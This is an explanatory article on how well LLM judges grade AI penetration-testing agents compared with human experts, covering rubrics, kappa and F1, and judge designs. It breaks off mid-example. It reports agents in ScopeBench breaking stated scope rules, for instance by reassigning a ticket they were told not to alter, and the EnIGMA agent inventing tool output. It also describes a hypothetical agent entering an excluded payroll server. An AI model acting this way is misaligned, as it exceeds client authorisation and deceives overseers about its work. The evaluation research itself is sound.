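# Can LLM judges reliably grade complex multi-step security tasks compared with human experts?

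## What has to be graded in a multi-step security task

A penetration test is an attack that an organisation orders against its own computer systems to find weaknesses before criminals use them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete test into reconnaissance, scanning for vulnerabilities, exploitation, privilege escalation (turning limited access into greater access), lateral movement from machine to machine, and reporting. The survey covers 81 papers, most of them published since 2023, and traces how large language models (LLMs) went from suggesting commands for a person to type in to running the attack tools themselves.

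An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions with tools until it finishes a task or stops. In a penetration test, the tools are mostly the ones a human tester would use, such as a command line, a network scanner and a password cracker. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Trajectories get long. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) set an agent on a practice network of five Windows machines and counted an average of 138 tool calls per test. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network and lets a model use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on one attempt.

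Three kinds of grader can mark a run like this. A programmatic grader is a fixed check in code, such as whether the agent submitted the correct secret string. A human expert can read the trajectory and give a verdict. An LLM judge is a language model that reads an agent's work and gives a verdict or score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid solution takes an unexpected form. It describes human experts as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. LLM judges can handle open-ended work and large volumes, but they can give different verdicts on the same work, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

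Automated tests also make grading mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 software-repair problems from a benchmark of 500 graded by automated tests. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was tests that reject working solutions over unstated details. The rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the review covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI later did a similar audit of the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

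### A running example

Suppose a company hires a testing firm, which sets an agent to work from one laptop on the company's office network. The agent must gain domain administrator rights, which give control over the accounts and machines in an entire Windows domain. It must never touch PAYROLL01, a server the company has excluded from the test. It must also avoid disrupting services and try several techniques before giving up. The example follows *PentestJudge*, by Caldwell and colleagues, in which the agent also had to become domain administrator and a sample requirement was that it "refrains from interacting with" one named machine.

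Each of these four requirements is a criterion, which a grader either marks as met or not met or scores on a short scale. A task's rubric is its full set of criteria. Gaining administrator rights is an outcome criterion because it concerns the end state. The other three are conduct criteria because they concern how the agent worked. Code can help grade all four, but it helps more with some than with others.

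| Criterion | What code can check | What needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain domain administrator rights | Whether an account that the agent controls has the rights | Very little |
| Never touch PAYROLL01 | Whether the server's name or address appears in a tool call | Whether an alias, a redirect or a network-wide scan amounted to touching it |
| Avoid disrupting services | Whether services kept answering during the test | Whether the agent caused an outage, or took a risk that happened not to end in one |
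| Try several techniques before giving up | How many commands the agent ran, and with which tools | Whether those were different techniques or one technique with small changes |

Code can search for the name PAYROLL01 in a second, but the search will miss an agent that reaches the server under another name. It will also flag an agent that asks the network for a list of its machines, which the agent may well be allowed to do. In a laboratory, the evaluator can record network traffic instead, which resolves much of the uncertainty. But if an agent copies PAYROLL01's backup from a file server, no traffic reaches PAYROLL01, and whether the agent "touched" it depends on what the client meant by the exclusion.

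How a rubric combines its criteria also matters. Rubrics in *PentestJudge* are trees. A broad requirement, such as respecting the scope of the test, splits into narrower ones until each leaf is a yes-or-no question, and every branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it. This average can hide a scope violation. If administrator rights carry a weight of 3 and the other criteria 1 each, an agent that takes over the domain and breaks into PAYROLL01 on the way still scores 5 out of 6. In *ScopeBench*, a benchmark of whether agents stay within stated limits, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule, under which one forbidden tool call puts the whole run out of scope. A client would probably agree with this rule, but it ignores severity, as Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge, so one stray request counts the same as an hour inside the payroll database.

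### Outcome, report and conduct

The four criteria leave out the written report, which the client pays for. An evaluator therefore has to grade the outcome, the report and the agent's conduct.

Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, not what the agent says about it. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, if the agent in the running example claims domain administrator rights in its closing message, the grader still needs to check the account.

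Reports are harder to grade. Anthropic's guide doesn't discuss penetration-test reports, but its advice on research reports carries over fairly well. It recommends checking that each claim has support and that the report covers the facts a good answer must include. For a penetration test, that means tracing each finding back to a tool result in the trajectory and checking whether the agent left out anything it found. Tracing matters because a report can include results that no tool returned. He and colleagues describe a failure that researchers observed in EnIGMA, an agent built for hacking competitions, which sometimes made up tool output without having called any tool. Experts can also disagree about whether a report is complete, and code can do little to assess completeness beyond checking for required items.

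The agent's conduct during the test is also separate from the quality of its report. An agent can test carefully and write a sloppy report, or test recklessly and report it honestly, including the hour it spent in the payroll database. A grader who reads only the report knows only what the agent chose to include about its conduct.

### What a captured flag leaves out

Most existing benchmarks grade only the outcome. They borrow the format of capture-the-flag competitions, in which the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. He and colleagues surveyed 19 benchmarks and found that most score the agent 1 for the right flag and 0 otherwise. An agent that completes every step except handing in the flag gets the same zero as one that never seriously tried. Unlike in real engagements, the organisers point the agent at one isolated machine that is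 guaranteed to have a weakness and has no active defences. The agent can do little damage there, so there is little reason to grade how it behaved.

Code can grade a multi-step task better if it checks more than the final result. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, place checkpoints along the task and credit each one only when the trajectory contains evidence that the agent reached it; an attempt isn't enough. In one of their tasks, the agent had to find a value, complete a series of other steps, and then use the value again. The checkpoints showed that in many failed runs Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had never seen the value, whereas the final results alone made it seem bad at reusing it. AISI's count of completed steps gives similar information about progress, but such checks measure only progress. On AISI's simulated network, Claude Mythos Preview, an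 Anthropic model, completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but that average doesn't show how carefully it worked.

Two attempts at the running example can both end with domain administrator rights. One agent cracks a weak password that it found on a file server, while the other steals an administrator's credentials from PAYROLL01. If the evaluator has hidden a flag that only a domain administrator can read, both agents submit the same string. An agent that took a prohibited shortcut (a route that the task's rules forbid, such as looking up a published solution) would submit that string too.

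*ScopeBench*, by Caldwell and colleagues, measures the gap with 30 tasks in which the agent can reach the flag only by breaking a stated rule. In one, the agent logs in to a helpdesk website as an ordinary user to test whether that user can read a restricted ticket. The agent is allowed to request the ticket directly, since that is the point of the test, but the request fails. It can then discover an internal address that lets it assign the ticket to itself and read it, although the client has asked it not to change who owns a ticket. Both actions are web requests to the same site from the same account, so telling them apart takes some understanding of what the client asked for.

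With this design, a captured flag proves a violation, but a missing flag is inconclusive. The agent may have obeyed the rules, got lost, or broken a rule without getting the flag. In 1,440 runs by eight models with rules in force, the flag check found 227 violations. An LLM judge then read the runs in which no flag was submitted and reported violations in 331 of them. In 46 of those, the flag appears in the tool output, so the agent had certainly broken a rule, but it never submitted the flag. The other 285 contained no flag for code to match. One expert checked a blinded sample and confirmed violations in 36 of the 50 runs where the judge had reported them. At that rate, about 240 of the 331 would be real violations, which is still more than the flag check found.

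Weak agents can also cross boundaries. Trinity-large-thinking, an open model, solved only 12.2% of the tasks when no rules applied, yet the judge reported 16 runs in which the model crossed a boundary without recovering the flag.

### Two meanings of compliance

"Compliance" can mean two things here, one of which is that the agent kept to its rules of engagement. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test. The parties need the rules before the test starts because they also give the testers authority to carry out the defined activities without asking again. That authority distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in. It covers only what the rules allow, so an agent inside PAYROLL01 has no permission to be there, however useful its findings are.

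Compliance can also mean that a client, auditor or regulator accepts a grade as evidence. Souppaya and Scarfone, in NIST's guide to security testing, mention that a test can verify compliance with a policy or other requirements as well as find weaknesses. Somebody outside the testing firm may then want proof that the test took place as agreed, and the judge's finding of "no violation" becomes part of that proof.

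An auditor may refuse to rely on a language model's verdict that the agent left PAYROLL01 alone, even if the verdict is correct. The auditor may also accept a verdict that is wrong. Better accuracy helps in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee that an auditor will accept the verdict.

### Why experts cannot read everything

In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell and colleagues reject having an experienced penetration tester read every trajectory, because it would take too much time and money and the skill is scarce. They price an expert at $120 an hour, and report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that graded a trajectory for $0.82, was 115 times cheaper. That implies about $94, or some 47 minutes of work, for an expert to grade one trajectory. At the same rate, grading the 1,440 runs in *ScopeBench* would take more than 1,100 hours and cost about $136,000. This estimate is rough, since those runs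 were limited to 100 tool calls and were graded on a single question rather than a whole rubric. But the *ScopeBench* judge cost an average of $0.23 per attempt during calibration, so expert grading would still cost far more after any plausible correction.

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators run the same task several times, and each repeat adds another trajectory to read.

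The evaluator also cannot hire cheaper graders. To grade "avoid disrupting services", a person has to know that guessing passwords against a live login page can lock employees out of their accounts, whereas cracking a stolen password file on one's own machine disrupts nothing. People who know this can usually earn money running security tests instead, so they are unlikely to grade for less.

In practice, experts read a sample and a model reads the rest. Caldwell and colleagues calibrated the *ScopeBench* judge on 100 trajectories that five people had labelled call by call, then checked it on 100 more from the new runs. Only one expert read the second batch, because reviewing long trajectories twice costs too much.

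## How agreement is measured and how far experts agree with one another

To test a judge, an evaluator has experts grade some of the same runs and compares the two sets of verdicts. The expert's verdict is the reference label. Several statistics can summarise the comparison, and the same judge can look much better on one than on another, mostly because violations are rare.

### One table, several scores

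Suppose the testing firm in the running example collects 1,000 verdicts on whether an agent broke a rule. The experts find 50 real violations. The judge catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 clean cases.

| | Expert: violation | Expert: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Judge: no violation | 5 | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 5 missed violations are false passes, because the judge marked the requirement as met and the expert marked it as unmet. The 38 wrong flags are false fails.

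Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, here (45 + 912) / 1,000, or 95.7%. That is only 0.7 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a judge that never flags anything, which would score 95% because it is right about all 950 clean cases.

Precision, the share of flags that are real, is 45 / 83, or 0.54, so nearly half of the flags that reach a human reviewer are false alarms. Recall, the share of real violations that the judge flags, is 45 / 50, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.68. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of only about 0.10, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05.

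These figures describe the violation class. The F1 for the clean class is 0.98. The plain average of the two F1 scores (macro-averaged F1) is 0.83, and the average weighted by class size is 0.96. The judge that never flags anything still has a weighted average of 0.93, although its F1 on violations is 0. Readers therefore need to know the class and the type of average to interpret a reported F1.

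Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each verdict. The judge flags 8.3% of cases and the experts flag 5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "violation" in 0.083 × 0.05 = 0.4% of cases and both would say "no violation" in 0.917 × 0.95 = 87.1%, for a total of 87.5%. Observed agreement is 95.7%, so kappa is (0.957 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875), or about 0.66. For the judge that never flags anything, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

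Researchers often describe kappa values with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, under which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The labels are conventions and don't reflect how serious an error is. The judge in the table has "substantial" agreement with the experts even though almost half its flags are wrong.

Raw agreement can be high even when kappa is low. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that read pictures and use tools, with a language model playing the user. One of its judges checks whether this simulated user behaved plausibly. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 conversations, but kappa was only 0.142. The annotator had failed 10 of the simulated users, and the judge caught 4 of those while failing 17 that the annotator had passed. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed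 with the annotator on 90.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. The judge in the table catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of clean cases. At those same rates, on 1,000 cases of which half are violations, its accuracy falls to 93%, but its kappa rises to 0.86 and its precision to 0.96. A study that adds violations to its sample to have enough of them to count will therefore report a higher kappa and precision than a client should expect on ordinary runs.

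Kappa also doesn't distinguish false passes from false fails. Ma and colleagues had three experts decide whether agents had completed their tasks in 100 runs. The experts passed 44 and failed 56 by majority vote. Four judge models then graded the same runs.

| Judge | Kappa | False passes (out of 56) | False fails (out of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.741 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.709 | 2 | 12 |
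| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.677 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 2 | 18 |

Qwen has the highest kappa but also the most false passes. Ma and colleagues preferred Claude 4.5 Sonnet because they wanted to avoid overstating what agents can do. A firm that checks for scope violations would probably make the same choice, because a false fail takes some of a reviewer's time, but a false pass means nobody tells the client that the agent accessed the payroll server.

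Some criteria need a scale instead of a yes or no. On a scale from 0 to 2, a disagreement between 1 and 2 is milder than one between 0 and 2, but plain kappa counts them the same. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close. With linear weights on this scale, identical scores get a credit of 1, neighbouring scores get ½ and opposite scores get 0. The evaluator then uses the average observed credit and the average credit expected by chance in the same formula as plain kappa.

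Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, which is a weaker requirement than agreement. If an expert scores three runs 1, 2 and 3 and the judge scores them 0, 1 and 2, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. Similarly, when Ma and colleagues re-scored all their runs with different judges, the judges ranked the agents in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. But the weakest agent succeeded on 11.6% of tasks according to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and on 21.3% according to Qwen. A consistent ranking may be enough for choosing between agents, but a client who asks how often an agent breaks the rules needs an accurate rate, which a high rank correlation does not guarantee.

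### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same run again, and valid if the verdict is right. Evaluators can measure reliability without experts, so they may be tempted to report only reliability and let readers assume the judge is also valid.

In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a judge whose scores are consistent but may not be valid. They built several judges, each grading one aspect of an agent's work, such as the quality of its plan or the efficiency of its actions. They ran the judges five times on a test set of 59 runs by a research agent and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of graders. The efficiency judge had an alpha of 0.934, the highest of the six reported. But when scores were grouped into three levels, it matched the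 human scores on only 35.6% of the test runs, the lowest of the six. Jia and colleagues suspect that it sometimes marks agents down for errors unrelated to efficiency, and a judge that applies its criterion wrongly in the same way every time will still be very consistent.

An appendix to the same study, however, gives the efficiency judge a kappa of 0.76 against humans on the test set. Unweighted kappa cannot exceed raw agreement when both are calculated from the same verdicts, so the appendix must use different human labels, a different grouping of the scores, or a weighted kappa. The main text describes one annotator whose scores a colleague verified, while the appendix describes three annotators, which may partly explain the difference. Jia and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures, so it is unclear how well this judge matches humans, and its alpha of 0.934 can't resolve that.

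A common remedy for inconsistency is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) does this for every subgoal of a task, and also uses the variance between runs to find cases where the judge is inconsistent. If the judge finds that the agent achieved a subgoal in a share *z* of the runs, the variance is *z*(1 − *z*). It is largest when the runs split evenly and zero when they all agree, even if they are all wrong.

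Majority voting helps only on cases that the judge gets right more than half the time. If runs are independent and the judge is right 80% of the time on a case, the majority of five runs is right 94% of the time. If the judge is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right 6% of the time. If a judge usually reads "touching PAYROLL01" too narrowly, voting makes the narrow reading more likely to prevail.

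Evaluators can also tune a judge for consistency. Jia and colleagues used an automatic prompt search to reduce the spread of the plan-quality judge's scores, and its alpha rose from 0.628 to 0.814. The search rewarded low spread, and a prompt that led the judge to give every run the same score would have none, so evaluators have to compare the judge with human labels again after such tuning.

Like kappa, alpha depends on the cases as well as on the judge. On a set of software-repair runs, the efficiency judge and the logical-consistency judge in the same study varied almost equally between repetitions, with average standard deviations of 0.041 and 0.038, but their alphas were 0.618 and 0.960. Alpha compares the variation between repetitions with the variation across all scores, so if a judge gives most runs similar scores, a little noise is enough to produce a low alpha.

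### How the design of a study changes the result

Le (2026) reviews 151 works in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* and points to careful comparisons of intrusion-detection algorithms that contradict one another. One study ranks random forests first, with 99.9% accuracy, another ranks deep feed-forward networks first, and a third favors recurrent networks. Le argues that differences in evaluation setup explain these contradictions better than differences between the algorithms do. Agreement figures for LLM judges are likely to conflict in the same way, because a few ordinary choices can change them a great deal.

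Measured agreement depends on what counts as a match. Jia and colleagues scored runs from 0 to 3. When they counted scores within one point of each other as a match, the efficiency judge agreed with humans on 94.9% of test runs. When they grouped the scores into three levels and required the same level, agreement was 35.6%. The looser rule is easy to satisfy, since a judge that gave every run a 1 would match every human score except 3.

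Averaging can hide large differences between criteria. Jia and colleagues report that their judges agreed with humans 73.1% of the time on average, but agreement ranged from 35.6% for efficiency to 88.1% for logical consistency. Averaging the criteria within a run can hide disagreement entirely. Suppose an expert says that the agent in the running example met every criterion except the ban on touching PAYROLL01, while the judge says that it met every criterion except trying several techniques. With equal weights, both give the run 3 out of 4. Comparing total scores would show perfect agreement, although the two disagree on half the criteria and the judge missed the violation that the client most wants to know about.

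The way an evaluator handles ambiguous cases can raise or lower the agreement rate. Suppose a judge and an expert reach the same verdict on 70 cases and opposite verdicts on 10, and the expert marks another 20 as too ambiguous to decide. Agreement is 70% if the evaluator counts the ambiguous cases as disagreements, 87.5% if the evaluator drops them, and 90% if the evaluator accepts any verdict on them as correct. Each choice is defensible for some purpose. Accepting any verdict makes sense when a client wouldn't mind either way, but many of the ambiguous cases come from conduct criteria, so this rule raises the score most where judging is hardest. A study should at least report how many cases it treated this way.

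The evaluator also chooses what the human annotators see. Ma and colleagues gave their experts exactly what the judge received: its instructions, the completion criteria, and a list of changes to the database the agent had worked with. The experts didn't see the judge's verdicts. This is a sensible way to test whether a judge and a person draw the same conclusions from the same material, because neither is given information the other lacks.

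Agreement between a judge and an expert who see the same material can't show whether that material was sufficient. Suppose the agent in the running example runs a script that opens a connection to PAYROLL01, but the trajectory contains only the script's name and its closing message. The judge and the expert will agree that there was no violation, but the client's network logs will show that both are wrong. To measure such errors, the evaluator has to give the experts more information than the judge gets.

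Measured agreement also depends on whether people label the runs themselves or check what the judge wrote. To measure how many known errors their judges found, Jia and colleagues had annotators read each judge's output and decide whether it had identified the error. By this measure, the judge of tool calls found 96.9% of the errors in its area. When another language model did the checking, the figure for the same prompts was 78.6%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to the model applying a stricter threshold. Either threshold may be reasonable, but the gap of 18 percentage points is larger than the difference between many competing judges.

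### How far experts agree

All of these statistics treat the reference label as correct. Having several experts grade the same work independently can test that assumption, but many studies of LLM judges report little about how closely their annotators agreed.

Ma and colleagues had three annotators, all experienced in designing tool-using agents, grade the same 100 runs on whether the agent had completed its task. Any two of them agreed on about 89% of runs, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.782. These figures imply that the three were unanimous on 84 runs and split two to one on 16. The conditions were fairly favourable to agreement, since each run had written completion criteria and the annotators could see which database entries had changed.

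Jia and colleagues report a "consensus judge agreement rate" between humans of 0.70 on the runs used for development and 0.67 on the test runs. These figures are harder to interpret because they don't define the statistic. If it is the share of matching scores, the annotators disagreed nearly a third of the time. If it corrects for chance, they disagreed less often than that. In either case, readers can't safely compare it with the study's kappas between judges and humans.

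The most informative results come from a study outside security. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work out what the components of small neural networks do. For each component, the agent proposes a hypothesis, plans an experiment to test it, and describes the component's role. It then describes the task that the whole network performs. Two computer science graduate students graded the results independently, without knowing which model had produced them. Two LLM judges also graded the results. The comparison between humans and judges uses the lower of the two human scores and the lower of the two judge scores. Agreement is measured by kappa, with linear weights for the two criteria that use a three-point scale.

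| What the graders assessed | Between the two humans | Between humans and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent identified the network's task | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Whether it described a component's role correctly | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Whether its planned experiment would test its hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Agreement between the humans about the planned experiments fell to 0.37 on a smaller set that covered agents built on four models instead of two. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the greater subjectivity of the question. Another likely reason is that the graders had no reference plan, so they had to decide for themselves what a good experiment would look like and how far the agent's plan fell short of it. For the network's task and each component's role, they had a reference answer and only had to compare two descriptions.

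Criteria about an agent's conduct in a penetration test have the same problem. Graders can check whether the agent gained administrator rights against a definite answer, just as they can check whether an agent identified the network's task. Judging whether it "tried several techniques before giving up" is more like judging whether an experiment is sound, because the grader needs a view of what a competent tester would have tried, and competent testers disagree about that.

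Agreement on the planned experiments also depended heavily on which human was compared with which judge. On the smaller set of 68 plans, kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.59 across the four student-judge pairs. A study with only one annotator and one judge could have reported any of these four values, and its readers could not have known how much the result depended on the pairing. Khan and colleagues decided not to use LLM verdicts on plan soundness as an official measure in their benchmark.

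None of these annotators graded security work. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found a kappa of 0.64 among five professional penetration testers. The experts' average F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the best LLM judge. Evaluators should expect some disagreement wherever a criterion calls for interpretation, although *PentestJudge* reports that its experts did not disagree.

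### What experts disagree about

A kappa of 0.64 or 0.46 shows how much experts disagree but not why. They may disagree about what happened, what a rule means, or how serious a breach was. Each kind of disagreement needs different treatment, and in each case adjudication (a discussion or a senior expert's ruling) serves a different purpose from a panel vote.

Disagreements over facts are the easiest to settle. If one expert says that the agent never contacted PAYROLL01 and another points to a connection in the middle of a list of 138 tool calls, an adjudicator can check the entry. A vote is a poor substitute, because two of three experts may have missed the same line. Voting does help with careless errors that experts make independently. If three experts make independent errors and each is right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. That advantage shrinks when the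 errors have a common cause, such as a misleading log message. If the record doesn't contain the fact, neither method can supply it, and the evaluator needs better records.

Disagreements over what a rule means are harder to resolve. Two experts can agree that the agent copied PAYROLL01's backup from the file server and still disagree over whether the exclusion covers the backup, which is for the client to settle. An adjudicator can give a provisional ruling, but it is useful only if it goes into the rubric and the experts apply it to every similar case, including those already labelled. Otherwise, some labels will follow one reading of the rule and some another. A panel vote can show that a rule is unclear, but a three-to-two vote doesn't establish which reading the client intended. Adding experts would show more precisely how opinion is split, but wouldn't settle the question.

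Experts can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about how severe it was. They may agree that the agent guessed passwords against a live login page, locked three employees out for ten minutes, and broke the rule against disrupting services, yet one calls the incident minor and another says it should have ended the test. Better definitions of the severity levels can narrow the gap, for example by saying how long an outage must last to count as serious. Some disagreement will remain because people weigh the same harm differently. A panel helps here because its median score represents professional opinion better than any one member's score. The evaluator should also keep the individual scores. If four experts call an incident minor and one says it should have stopped the test, the client may well want to hear from that expert.

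Rules for combining graders' scores also depend on a judgment about which grading errors are worse. Khan and colleagues used the lower of two scores, which suits their purpose because they considered it worse to give too much credit to a wrong explanation than too little to an incomplete one. But this rule doesn't show which grader was right. If one grader gives a 2 and the other a 0, the combined score is 0 under this rule and 1 under averaging, though neither grader gave a 1.

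How an evaluator should treat a disagreement depends on which kind it is. Scores alone don't show that, but a short reason from the expert with each verdict usually does. The evaluator should also calculate agreement before the experts discuss their verdicts, because once an adjudicator has settled every dispute, the final labels agree completely and don't show which cases were hard. Having a second person score the runs independently is more informative than having them check a colleague's scores, since a checker who already knows the answer may accept it too readily.

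### What it means to match or beat the experts

Claims that a judge "matches human experts" often rest on comparing two kappas, one between the judge and the experts' combined label and one between pairs of experts. Ma and colleagues, for example, describe their chosen judge's kappa of 0.709 as close to the "inter-annotator ceiling" of 0.782.

The comparison favours the judge, because the judge is compared with the majority label while each expert is compared with another single expert. Voting removes some individual mistakes, so a majority label is steadier than any one expert's. The same data can be used to compare everyone with the majority. The three experts split on 16 of the 100 runs, with one dissenter each time, so the average expert disagreed with the majority about 5 times, while the judge disagreed with it 14 times. This version somewhat favours the experts, since each expert's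 own vote counts towards the majority. A fair comparison would score the judge and each expert against the same group of other experts, leaving out the expert being tested.

It would help to know where the judge's 14 departures fell. If most were among the 16 split runs, the judge mainly took the minority side on questions that experts themselves dispute, but if most were among the 84 unanimous runs, it got wrong what every expert found clear. Overall agreement and kappa are the same in both cases, though the judge is much worse in the second. Evaluators can show which case applies with little extra work by reporting the judge's errors on unanimous and split runs separately.

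At least on matters of fact, a judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other. If three experts are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, any two of them agree on 82% of cases. A judge that is always right would agree with any one of them on 90% of cases, and with their majority on about 97%. The most likely explanation for such a result would be that the judge makes fewer mistakes than the experts.

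Expert labels alone can't show that a judge is more accurate than the experts, because whenever the judge is right and the label is wrong, the comparison counts an error against the judge. Jia and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their judges against errors that experts had annotated earlier. On review, they found that the judges had also flagged genuine errors that the annotators had missed. The scoring treated these as false alarms, so the judges' reported precision is probably too low. But the people who decided that the extra flags were genuine had read the judges' arguments first, which may have influenced them. Stronger evidence would come from a source that depends on neither the judge nor the experts. For instance, an evaluator could use network logs to establish whether anything contacted PAYROLL01, and then check whether the judge and the experts noticed.

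Logs cannot settle a dispute about what a rule means. Until the client decides whether copying the backup counts, there is no correct answer for the judge or the experts to find. After that, the judge can do better than the experts only by applying the client's ruling more consistently. On severity, the judge might predict the panel's median rating better than a typical member does. That would be useful, but predicting professional opinion well would not show that the judge can independently assess how serious the incident was.

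Matching the level of agreement between experts may also mean very little if the experts often disagree. When the judges that Khan and colleagues used rated the soundness of planned experiments, they reached a kappa of 0.48 with the humans. This matched human performance by the usual comparison, but the two humans often disagreed and reached only 0.46 with each other. For a client who wants to know whether an agent "avoided disrupting services", a judge's agreement with experts could not offer much reassurance unless the experts agreed with each other more than that.

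## How a model judge examines a long record

A judge can agree with an expert only if it finds the part of the record that determines the verdict, and the records of security tasks are long. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges, and many of the transcripts are as long as a novel. People struggle with such records too. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues had four people label 60 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges for *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026). The early attempts often took several hours each to label, and later ones still took up to an hour.

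Designs for LLM judges differ mainly in how much of the record the model sees at once and what it compares the record with.

### Reading the whole record in one prompt

The simplest design puts the full trajectory and the criterion into one prompt and asks for a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the agent's work, C is everything else the evaluator supplies, such as the rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge relies only on these inputs and what it learned in training.

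This judge reads the full record directly, without relying on searches or summaries. It can't miss a line by searching for the wrong word, and it can connect a password that the agent found early on with a login a hundred tool calls later.

The design fails outright when the trajectory is longer than the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Even when the trajectory fits, the judge can overlook one line among 138 tool calls. Grading is also expensive because the judge has to reread the whole trajectory for each criterion. The evaluator can avoid this by asking about all the criteria in one prompt, but then a single misreading can make several verdicts wrong.

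### Summarising first

Al-Kaswan and colleagues use one model to condense the trajectory into a step-by-step summary, working in chunks if necessary. A second model reads the summary and marks each checkpoint as passed or failed. They tried three summarising models and four judges, and measured agreement with the human labels using average kappa.

| Summariser | Kappa with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | With Gemini 3 Flash as judge | With Grok 4.1 Fast as judge | With GPT 4.1 Nano as judge |
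|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of judge. Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the best judges when it read Gemini's summaries and the worst when it read its own. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that weak summaries erase or distort technical evidence. Erasure alone probably can't explain the negative kappa values, because a judge that found no evidence would fail every checkpoint, which gives a kappa of 0. Kappa falls well below 0 only when the labels are systematically wrong, so either the summaries described things that hadn't happened or something else in the pipeline went wrong.

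Summaries are especially risky for conduct criteria. A summariser describing an agent's progress will probably mention when the agent became administrator, but it may well omit a failed attempt to connect to PAYROLL01. The judge then cannot tell that anything is missing.

### Letting the judge search

A judge can also keep the full record and look things up in it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for software development. Its judge could map a project's files, locate the ones relevant to a requirement and read them before deciding. On the work of one coding agent, it matched the consensus of three human experts on 90% of requirements, compared with 60% for a plain LLM judge. Grading the work of all three agents in the study took it about two hours, compared with 11 minutes for the plain judge. The plain judge still cost about the same, roughly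 $30, because it processed a lot of irrelevant text.

Zhuge and colleagues removed their judge's memory of earlier verdicts, because one wrong verdict could lead to others, and its planning module, because it was unstable.

*PentestJudge*, by Caldwell and colleagues, applies the idea to the trajectory itself. A separate instance of the judge grades each leaf of the rubric. It sees the requirement and instructions for that category of requirement, but not the leaf's weight. It can look up which tools the agent had, search the inputs and outputs of the agent's tool calls, and save notes on what it finds. The notes let a small model work through hundreds of calls without holding them all in its context window. They carry some of the risk that Zhuge and colleagues found, but since every leaf has a separate judge, a wrong note should affect only one verdict.

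This separation can make an agent lose credit twice for the same omission. One requirement said that an agent should not repeat scans for data it already had. Claude Sonnet 4 failed one agent on it for scanning too little, which another requirement already covered. A judge that had seen the whole rubric might have avoided this.

### Following one criterion through the record

Suppose the judge has to decide whether the agent in the running example touched PAYROLL01. The client counts any connection to the server as touching it, even a scan. The judge starts with the list of tools and sees that the agent had a command line, so almost any call could have reached the network.

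The judge searches the inputs of all 138 calls for "PAYROLL01" and finds nothing. A careless judge would pass the agent at this point, but a better one also searches the outputs and finds the name in call 12, where the agent asked for a list of machines in the domain. That request was allowed, but the list includes the server's address, 10.0.4.17.

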